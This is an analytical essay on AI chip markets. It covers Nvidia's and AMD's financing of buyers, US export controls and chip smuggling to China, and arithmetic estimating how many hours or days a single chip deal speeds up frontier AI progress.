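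**AMD** offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. In October 2025 it announced that OpenAI would install up to six gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, OpenAI received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. It earns the shares in stages, as it installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The warrant therefore works like a rebate, and OpenAI has to find the money for the first chips elsewhere. If it can, it could presumably have bought a similar amount from Nvidia. The warrant probably did more to win OpenAI's business for AMD than to increase what OpenAI could buy in the first year.

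**Neoclouds** depend on sellers the most. Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares and promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of its computing capacity through April 2032 if CoreWeave can't sell it to others. Nvidia's commitments to all neoclouds were $32 billion in October 2026, down from $36 billion three months earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Kress said the support takes effect only if the partner builds and delivers the capacity. In return, Nvidia sells the chips and gets a share of rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

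A promise like this can increase purchases even if Nvidia never pays. Suppose a neocloud has $1 billion of its own. If lenders will cover half the cost of a data centre, it can build one costing $2 billion. If Nvidia's promise persuades them to cover 80%, it can build one costing $5 billion. Huang's claim that CoreWeave wouldn't exist without Nvidia's support is self-serving, but it is plausible for a young company that borrows most of what it spends.

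### Does the money just go round in a circle?

Critics call these deals circular because the seller's money comes back as revenue. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand. On this view, the investment and the sale cancel out, and the reported growth means little.

The overlap between investors and suppliers is large. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, studied 1,246 AI companies and found that 55.2% of the investment they received from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies. By value, 46.4% of the investment between AI companies was between companies that also traded with each other. But Világgazdaság points out that the BIS counted the whole value of each funding round, including money from outsiders. The percentages therefore show how often the relationships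 overlap, but don't measure how much money returned to the companies that invested it.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that even if all $58.1 billion of its direct share investments had come back as chip orders, the money would have paid for about 27% of its sales in the last two of those three quarters, and a smaller share of sales across all three. Guarantees are harder to assess because they can support large purchases without any cash from Nvidia. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, puts Nvidia's total financing of customers at just under $700 billion. That looks too high, because the share purchases, guarantees and neocloud commitments that Nvidia reported in November add up to about $208 billion.

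More importantly, the developer keeps the chips even when the seller gets its money back. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia has its $10 billion back and owns part of the developer, which has in effect paid for the chips with shares. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia can accept riskier shares than an investor who has to give up the full $10 billion. Critics can fairly doubt that the developer is worth the price, but it can still train models on the chips.

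During a shortage, though, Nvidia could have sold those chips to another customer for cash, so the investment mostly changes who gets them that year.

The argument that seller financing expands later supply depends on timing and on buyers with weak credit. Huang has argued that frontier AI companies are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars to get started. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s web of AI bets* reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, says Nvidia looks for parts of the industry that invest too little and fills the gap. With financing in 2025, a developer could sign contracts that it would otherwise have signed in 2026, and manufacturers would see the demand a year sooner.

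How much sooner is unclear, because other investors might have provided the money. Kress says more sources of capital are becoming available as the market matures. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises grew 18% in the quarter when its neocloud commitments fell, so those customers may need less help than before. This is weak evidence, because commitments from earlier quarters may have financed some of the purchases. Seller financing probably made the most difference for neoclouds and for Anthropic in 2025, and very little for the hyperscalers, which have other ways to pay.

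Luria also considers it better for Microsoft to buy chips because OpenAI has paying customers than for CoreWeave to buy chips with Nvidia's money. A foundry planning for 2028 has to distinguish these two kinds of demand, which is harder than it looks. Wei took comfort from the cloud companies' wealth, but part of their future income comes from developers that rely on suppliers for funding. OpenAI alone has committed to buying $250 billion of services from Microsoft. If manufacturers mistake financed orders for independent demand, they will build more factories than they otherwise would, at least until the customers stop paying.

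### If demand collapsed

The usual cautionary example is Cisco, which lent internet companies money to buy its networking equipment. Foroohar writes that when the boom ended, the companies couldn't repay, Cisco cut its lending, and orders fell further. Nvidia would face the same loop, and Kisner calls it "double exposed" because the shares it owns would lose value just as its sales fell.

Much of the extra compute would still be available after such a crash. Frontier developers with cash could rent idle chips cheaply, and bankrupt neoclouds' chips would go to new owners. Component makers would also keep producing for a time, since Nvidia has already committed to $203 billion of purchases for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. The Ohio guarantee would apply only to finished buildings. If demand collapsed in 2027, before any of them was ready, Nvidia would owe nothing under it, and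 some of the buildings might never open.

Railways are a more hopeful precedent, despite the busts during their expansion. Foroohar cites research suggesting that without them, American farmland would have been worth over 60% less in 1890. But AI chips lose their value much faster than railway lines. Power connections and factory buildings would last longer than the chips, and companies could use them in a later recovery.

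The crash would affect new factories most. Manufacturers would cancel or postpone them, as memory makers did in 2023, causing a shortage several years later. Seller financing could therefore speed up AI for a few years and then slow it down, if it deepened the crash. Investors who lost money would have been right to distrust the orders, even though developers had already used the chips to train better models.

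## What export controls on China show about withholding chips

No large seller has refused to supply frontier developers as a group, so any estimate of what a refusal would do must rest on arithmetic and a few partial cases. US export controls on China are the closest thing to a test. Since October 2022 they have barred Nvidia and almost every other maker of leading AI chips from selling their best products to Chinese companies.

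### The rules since 2022

The 2022 rule covered any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The limit depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia designed a version for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department switched to measuring processing power per unit area of silicon. It also extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power.

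*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the US government stopped sales of the H20 as well in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later. The Chinese government then restricted the imports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the much stronger H200. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), exports could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States or reduce American customers' supply, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff.

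Few H200s reached China. By May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing and the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. At the reported price of $27,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would cover at most about 89,000 H200s.

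On 17 November Colette Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping US-approved H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

This record shows the effect of refusing to sell most clearly up to the middle of 2025. After that, China's government was also refusing the chips, so the low imports of 2026 are little evidence of what American sellers could have achieved alone.

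### How China got compute anyway

Chinese developers had four sources of compute: chips the rules still allowed, chips from Chinese makers, smuggled chips, and chips rented in other countries. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the first three. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for rented chips.

| Source | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of the H20 | About 220,000 H100-equivalents | 2024 to April 2025 |
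| Huawei's production | About 880,000 H100-equivalents | 2026 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and equals about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. It combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Half of those reported chips come from one American indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each seems to sell. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected,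 and its guess ranges from 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics support the claim that smuggling was large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Those would provide less than 4% of the compute that Nvidia ships that year. Much of Huawei's output has relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its best 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

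Renting chips abroad may have become Chinese companies' largest source of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top chip importers. In January 2025, the founder of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

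On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Its new rule requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks. It can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre if the owner starts renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

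The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five times the yearly rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the autumn, although the forecast may include other customers in the affected countries. Kress replied that the rule would not reduce revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, those customers will buy the chips that the rule keeps from Chinese developers.

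### How much the controls held back

Despite the leaks, the controls probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought. Before they began, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. Since 2022, China has ended up with only about 10% of the world's AI compute, including Chinese-made chips, while the United States has ended up with 72%.

Suppose that without controls China would have had a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, or 4 million. Legal imports and domestic production gave it about 1.3 million, a shortfall of 2.7 million. Smuggled chips filled about a quarter of that gap by the median estimate, and more than half by the upper estimate. So d, the share of refused chips that a buyer replaces in the earlier refusal example, was somewhere around 0.25, before counting rented chips.

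This calculation is crude. American spending on AI grew so fast after 2022 that China's share might have fallen anyway, and Chinese companies might have bought fewer Huawei chips if they could have bought Nvidia's. But smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so even a buyer who found replacements got fewer chips for the same money.

### Chinese models stayed close behind

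The best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and no Chinese model took the lead.

Seven months is a short lag for such a large difference in hardware. If capability depended only on compute, and compute grew 2.6 times a year, then having a seventh as much would put a country

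ln(72 / 10) / ln(2.6) = 2.1 years

behind. The comparison is rough because American companies divide their chips among more developers and many more users, and because it leaves out what Chinese developers rent abroad. Even so, they seem to have got closer than their compute alone would suggest.

Part of the explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers can borrow tested methods and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation can help developers catch up, but it is unlikely to put them ahead because it requires a stronger model to copy.

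Scarcity also pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives two examples: processing many users' requests in large batches, and running the stages of answering a request on different machines.

The closeness of Chinese models doesn't show that their developers managed without American chips, however. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware, and that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of its next model. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to export to China.

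Chinese developers say they are short of compute. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". Such statements can serve as excuses or lobbying, but the companies' behaviour supports them. They ordered about two million H200s when it looked as if they could get them, and some buyers paid smugglers double.

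### The case that sales strengthen Chinese developers

People who oppose selling to China argue roughly as follows:

1. Chinese developers want more compute than they can get.
2. Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap soon.
3. Exported chips would therefore add to China's compute instead of replacing chips from Huawei.
4. Developers would use enough of the extra compute for training and research to get better models sooner.

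The evidence for the shortage is good, and the limits on Huawei's output support the next two steps. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 doesn't displace a Huawei sale. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, also expected exports to add to China's supply and do little to slow Chinese chipmaking.

Estimates of how much computing power H200 sales would add in China vary widely. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. But he wrote before the January rule, which allows far fewer. CNAS (2026) puts the rule's limit at the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) puts it at up to a million, which it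 estimates is about four times what China could make in the year.

That multiple now looks too high. Exporting a million H200s would supply about a million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI later estimated Huawei alone makes in a year. Much of the difference between the estimates probably comes from Epoch AI's finding that Huawei used stockpiled foreign memory and slower Chinese memory. McGuire treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as an extreme assumption, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many.

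A million H200s would still matter. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output brings that to 2.9 million. Another million would raise the total by about a third, which is equal to 113 days of growth at 2.6 times a year. The effect on models would probably be smaller, since Chinese models have lagged by less than a third of what the country's lag in compute would predict. If the same ratio applied to the extra chips, Chinese models would arrive about a month earlier.

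The effect would be greater if one developer got a large share. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. But DeepSeek might not get them, because the approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, which all have other uses for chips.

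### What exports to China cost American developers

The Institute for Progress also asks who would go without if Nvidia made more H200s for China. It treats high-bandwidth memory as the scarce input. An H200 uses six stacks of it, and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight stacks of the same kind, so each H200 takes the memory of 6/8 = 0.75 of a B200. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H200 about 1,979, so

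(0.75 × 4,500) / 1,979 ≈ 1.7

Each new H200 for China would deprive American customers of 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. With a million of them, American customers would lose about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly 7% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

This is a maximum, because it assumes memory makers can't increase output at all. It also applies only to new chips. The Institute for Progress found only weak evidence that selling the H200s already in stock would take anything from American buyers, who had mostly moved on to newer models. But Nvidia briefly moved H200 production capacity to its newest chips in March 2026, which suggests the trade-off is real.

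The controls may therefore have sped up frontier AI. If American developers make the best models, moving chips from China to the United States helps them build the next record-setting model sooner, while slowing the developers in second place. Supporters of the controls who mainly want America to lead will welcome both effects, but people who want AI as a whole to slow down should be less pleased.

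By contrast, nobody trains anything on the H200s in Hong Kong while they sit in storage. Keeping that many finished chips out of use during a shortage took action by two governments.

### The case that refusal builds a rival

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against the controls, and some authors at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, hold a similar view. Their argument has these steps:

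1. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips buy Chinese ones.
2. The money and experience help Chinese chipmakers improve faster than they otherwise would.
3. If American companies could sell freely, China would do less to replace them.
4. Countries that build their AI on American technology give the United States influence, which it loses by refusing to sell.

The first step of Huang's argument is hard to dispute, even though he had billions of dollars of sales at stake. In 2024, about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China, where the company could still sell its slower models, while Huawei made 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese companies evidently preferred Nvidia while they had the choice. Huawei has since gained customers. It expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in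 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

The second step is weaker in the short run. More demand helps a manufacturer grow only if it can make more chips, and Huawei is limited more by shortages of memory and advanced factories than by a lack of customers. American and allied controls on chipmaking machines keep Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, about two generations behind TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, even if Huawei meets its own targets.

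Over a longer period, orders pay for factories in China, as they do in Taiwan. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030 to make up for its older factories. So the controls could plausibly give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had. Nobody knows how much stronger, because China already wanted to make its own chips before 2022.

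The attempt to reverse course in 2025 and 2026 is the best evidence on whether sales would weaken that ambition. Some American officials had come to think that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing responded by limiting the imports and telling companies to buy Chinese chips. This counts against the idea that selling now would make China stop. It doesn't refute Huang entirely, since Washington's earlier cutoffs may have led Beijing to distrust American supply. McGuire thinks Beijing blocked the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

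The claim about influence is the hardest to test. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) summarises Huang's argument that AI systems around the world should be built on American technology. Dependence on Nvidia's software gave Washington something to withhold, but a government can use that leverage only by threatening to stop sales, and each threat gives the customer another reason to switch suppliers.

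The two arguments mostly concern different periods. Through about 2028, chip exports would probably add more to Chinese computing power than they took away from Huawei. After that, their effect on Chinese chipmaking could matter more, but there is too little evidence to say how much more.

### Refusing an American developer

A single American company that refuses to sell to an American developer has much less power than these controls. The rules bind Nvidia, AMD and TSMC at once, and breaking them is a crime. Chinese buyers still replaced perhaps a quarter of what they lost, and more counting rentals, despite high prices and the risk of seizure. A developer in California could legally turn to another cloud company right away, so its d would usually be much higher.

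Chinese developers also had stronger competitors to learn from. If sellers withheld chips from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, those companies would have no stronger model to distil and fewer tested ideas to borrow. The seven-month Chinese lag is therefore a poor guide to how much an industry-wide refusal would slow the frontier, and probably understates the effect.

The argument that withholding chips helps create a rival also applies at home, though less strongly. A developer that is refused chips has more reason to design its own, as OpenAI already does, or to pay another company to design them. Unlike Huawei, it could have them made at TSMC with the best memory available, though at first this would mostly take production away from other customers.

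## Estimating the effect of one deal

To estimate what a single deal does, start with its size x, as a fraction of frontier developers' compute when the chips start work. Multiply that by its additionality a, and convert the result into time with the growth factor G:

days gained = 365 × ln(1 + a·x) / ln(G)

A deal for 61,000 H100-equivalents equals 1% of the computing power the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025. If all of it is additional, it equals 3.8 days of growth at G = 2.6. Nobody has measured how much of any AI chip deal is additional, so every result below is illustrative.

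### Three versions of the same deal

Suppose first that supply is fixed. In the first refusal example, 6% of the chips were a net addition, so the deal brings capabilities forward by 0.06 × 3.8 days, or about 5.5 hours.

Now suppose the deal creates lasting new demand. The earlier long-run estimate for this case was 0.67 extra chips per chip sold. If those extra chips existed immediately, the gain would be about 2.6 days. If they arrive two years later, when developers' compute is about 6.8 times larger, the gain falls to about 9 hours.

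The 5.5 hours and the 9 hours shouldn't be added because they apply to models built at different times. After two years, the 5.5-hour lead has shrunk to about 50 minutes.

The 9-hour estimate is also too high for most refusals. If a developer finds 70% of its chips elsewhere, that demand still reaches the factories through another seller. Only the other 30% disappears, so the later effect of refusing is under 3 hours.

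### Amazon's first gigawatt for Anthropic

The agreement that Amazon and Anthropic announced in April 2026 is a good real example because part of it had a specific capacity and date. According to Epoch AI, the target was to bring one gigawatt of Trainium capacity online in 2026.

Converting gigawatts to chips takes some guesswork. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports on a memo in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's median of 1,190,000 H100-equivalents by that figure gives 850,000 per gigawatt. OpenAI's own disclosed capacity gives a similar ratio, about 917,000, which helps because a competitor's pitch to investors isn't an ideal source. Both ratios may be low for new equipment, since leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year.

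The comparison also has to use developers' compute at the end of 2026. If their 2025 total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents grows 2.6 times in a year, it will reach about 15.9 million by then. Amazon's gigawatt is about 5.3% of that. Dividing by the 2025 total instead would give 14% and exaggerate the effect.

| Assumption | Deal equal to 1% | Amazon's first gigawatt (5.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is additional | 3.8 days | 20 days |
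| Supply is fixed and 6% is additional | 5.5 hours | 1.2 days |
| 0.67 new chips per chip sold, available at once | 2.6 days | 13 days |
| The same new chips, two years later | 9 hours | 2 days |

For a deal this large, 6% is probably too low, because big orders are harder to replace and nobody keeps a spare gigawatt ready. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that developers can often rent hundreds or a few thousand GPUs within days, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. If Anthropic could have replaced only 30% of the capacity within the year, additionality would be 14% and the gain about 2.8 days.

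The deal mattered much more to Anthropic than to frontier developers as a group. The OpenAI memo projected that Anthropic would reach three to four gigawatts by the end of 2026, so Amazon's gigawatt would have supplied roughly 40% to 60% of the capacity Anthropic added that year.

The estimate is very different for Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI rented to Anthropic. Its 300,000 H100-equivalents were about 3.3% of the five developers' compute by May 2026, allowing for growth since December. That would amount to almost 13 days if SpaceXAI had otherwise rented the chips to companies such as banks and retailers. But SpaceXAI trains frontier models itself, and Google was its other large tenant, so a frontier developer might have used the chips even without the deal.

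The rental could even have lowered frontier developers' total. Suppose, without the deal, SpaceXAI had used all 300,000 itself and Anthropic had found 90,000 elsewhere, half of them from companies outside the frontier group. Frontier developers would then have had 45,000 more than they did with the deal. This assumes SpaceXAI would have kept the whole site in use, which outsiders can't check.

### The closest published estimate

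Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a chip deal. The closest is in the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT. The argument in the comments was about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI by attracting investment.

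One commenter thought the world was investing $200–500 billion in AI and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to this. Christiano accepted that an increase of 2–5% was plausible. He guessed that this could bring artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year.

Putting 2% and 5% into the formula above gives 7.6 and 18.6 days, or about one to two and a half weeks. The agreement with Christiano's estimate is encouraging, but it isn't strong confirmation, because he was guessing and was considering money, some of which pays for staff and products, whereas the formula is based on chips.

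The other commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks for the same $10 billion. He thought this money was aimed at general AI much more directly than most investment in the field, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long.

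Their disagreement matters for chip deals because the formula doesn't account for races. A routine renewal with a cloud company probably doesn't start a race, but a $100 billion partnership might if rivals respond by ordering more than they had planned.

### Which input matters most

Additionality changes the answer most. The table starts from the 5.5-hour case and changes one input at a time. For additionality, it uses two combinations from the earlier refusal table. For developers' compute, it uses a range from the sum of the lower ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals to the sum of the upper ends, which is probably wider than the 90% interval for the total.

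| Input | Values tried | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | 2% to 42% | 1.8 hours to 1.6 days |
| Yearly growth of compute | 4 times to 1.5 times | 3.8 to 13 hours |
| The five developers' compute | 8.8 million to 4.3 million H100-equivalents | 3.8 to 7.9 hours |
| Role of compute in algorithmic progress | None to all of it | 2.6 to 5.5 hours |
| Share of the extra chips used for research | Half to all | 5.5 to 11 hours |

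The high end for additionality is 21 times the low end, while no other input in the table changes the result by more than a factor of about 3.5. The last row leaves out the extreme case in which every extra chip serves customers and the immediate gain is close to zero.

More research on scaling laws or algorithms would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. It would help more to know who is next in line for the chips and where the buyer would go if refused. A cloud company's sales manager may have a waiting list that shows who is next better than any public data, but outsiders have to guess at both.

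For capacity that comes from new factories, the delay matters about as much as the supply response.

### When one deal tips the balance

Manufacturers build whole factories at a time, so an average of 9 hours doesn't mean that each deal brings every model forward by 9 hours.

Suppose a new factory would make 2 million H100-equivalents a year, and the manufacturer will build it a year sooner if orders reach some threshold. At 0.67 extra chips per chip sold, a deal for 61,000 H100-equivalents adds about 41,000 on average. That average could come from a 1-in-49 chance that the deal pushes orders past the threshold and adds the factory's whole first year of output. If it does, and those chips arrive in two years, they bring capabilities forward by about 18 days. Otherwise, the deal adds nothing. The expected gain, averaged over both outcomes, is still about 9 hours.

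Intel came close to describing such a threshold in public. In a 2025 filing, it warned that it might pause or abandon 14A, its planned next generation of manufacturing technology, if it couldn't win a significant outside customer. Some of its factory expansions were also at risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel might cancel 14A process node development and the following nodes*. TechSpot reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts he wanted customers to commit to volumes before he spent money on capacity. It seemed that an order from one large chip designer could decide whether TSMC would face another competitor in making the most advanced chips.

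The threshold was less sharp than the filing suggested. By the middle of 2026, Intel had moved high-volume production forward from 2029 to 2028, starting with trial production of its own chips. Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* (2026) noted that Intel still needed major orders from customers. Better technical results had evidently partly substituted for a big contract. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate how much depends on the next customer, so a statement like Intel's is weak evidence that a particular deal would be decisive.

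Training runs can have thresholds too. But Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If such a developer lost 61,000 chips, it could drop some experiments or tighten usage limits and still train its next model. A start-up with 60,000 chips would have to cancel much more.

The largest runs are more vulnerable because they need many chips with fast connections between them. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, over 40% of Anthropic's total. Losing a site like that could well delay a model by months, even if Anthropic eventually found as many chips spread across several clouds.

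The average is a sensible guide for a salesperson who doesn't know where the thresholds are, but one who does know should take them into account. If a lender will finance a data centre only after one more tenant signs, the contract with that tenant matters far more than most contracts of its size. A small extra order from a customer with a million chips probably matters less than the average.

### Why the deals don't add up to the company

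Adding up the effects of Nvidia's individual deals would greatly underestimate the effect of its withdrawal. Refusing one deal has a small effect because every other deal still goes ahead, so the refused buyer can rent Nvidia chips from someone else and Nvidia can sell to the next customer. Neither would be possible if Nvidia withdrew.

Suppose frontier developers' compute grows from 100 to 260 units in a year, and Nvidia supplies 66% of the 160 new units, or about 106, in line with its share of the world's AI computing capacity. At 6% additionality, the losses from cancelling each of its deals on its own add up to 6.3 units, or a delay of 9 days. If Nvidia stopped selling altogether, and its rivals used the freed wafers and memory to replace half of the missing units, developers would lose 53 units, a delay of about 87 days.

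The 50% is a guess. Rivals might replace much less in the first year, since they would have to redesign chips and rewrite software. On the other hand, frontier developers could outbid other users for the remaining chips. Even if rivals replaced 80% of Nvidia's chips, the delay would be about 32 days, more than three times the combined effect of the separate deals.

Adding up separate effects can also overstate the total. The separate impacts of ASML and TSMC could add up to 200% of the chip supply, because the chips require both companies. Likewise, if a data centre can get a loan only if all ten of its tenants sign contracts, the effects of those contracts add up to ten data centres, although only one exists.

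Christiano had a related worry about the ChatGPT argument. He argued that if people credit one product with such a large effect, and then do the same for OpenAI, Google's decisions and the invention of the Transformer, the total soon exceeds all the variation to be explained. A reply in the thread pointed out that variances have to add up, not effect sizes. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion up or down, because 100 × 10² = 100². Those effects add up to $1,000 billion in size, but many of them cancel out. Individual effects can therefore be large, but there can't be many large ones if they all push in the same direction.

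### Is "5.5 hours" false precision?

A figure like 5.5 hours can look absurd when its main input is a guess. Nobody could observe a model arriving 5.5 hours early, and developers choose launch dates for many reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), even its intervals for developers' compute involve some guesswork.

The decimals are there only to make the arithmetic easy to check. In the fixed-supply case, a deal equal to 1% of frontier compute probably brings capabilities forward by between an hour or two and a couple of days. That range is wide, but anyone who believes such a deal speeds up AI by three months still has to explain how, because 1% more compute gives only 3.8 days even if every chip is additional. A claim that the deal has no effect at all also needs an explanation of why replacement would be complete and immediate.

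Arguments that avoid numbers also rest on guesses. A salesperson who says "they would just buy elsewhere" assumes that additionality is zero, and a critic who counts every chip sold assumes that it is 100%. If someone writes down an estimate of 6%, other people can at least dispute it.

The objection is stronger when applied to effects the formula leaves out. If announcing a deal leads a rival to order just as many extra chips, the effect could roughly double. If the announcement alarms a government into limiting data centres, the deal could slow AI down. Widening the range for additionality wouldn't account for either possibility.

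## Whether faster capability progress is harmful

If a chip sale brings the next generation of models forward by 5.5 hours, the world gets both their benefits and their dangers 5.5 hours sooner. Whether that is good or bad depends on what would have happened in that time. For example, a researcher might have found a flaw in a model's training, or a patient might have died waiting for a drug.

Whether faster progress is harmful also depends on when the time is lost. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, extra time is most valuable once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Mistakes are more dangerous then, and the systems are capable enough to help with safety work. The group's members give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will fully automate programming.

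The lead from a chip sale shrinks as total compute grows, so a sale made today mostly shortens the time before the most dangerous period. Chips first used during that period would shorten the period itself.

### The case that speed is dangerous

Safety research, testing and lawmaking don't automatically speed up when models improve faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts slow political institutions with AI, which he says went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

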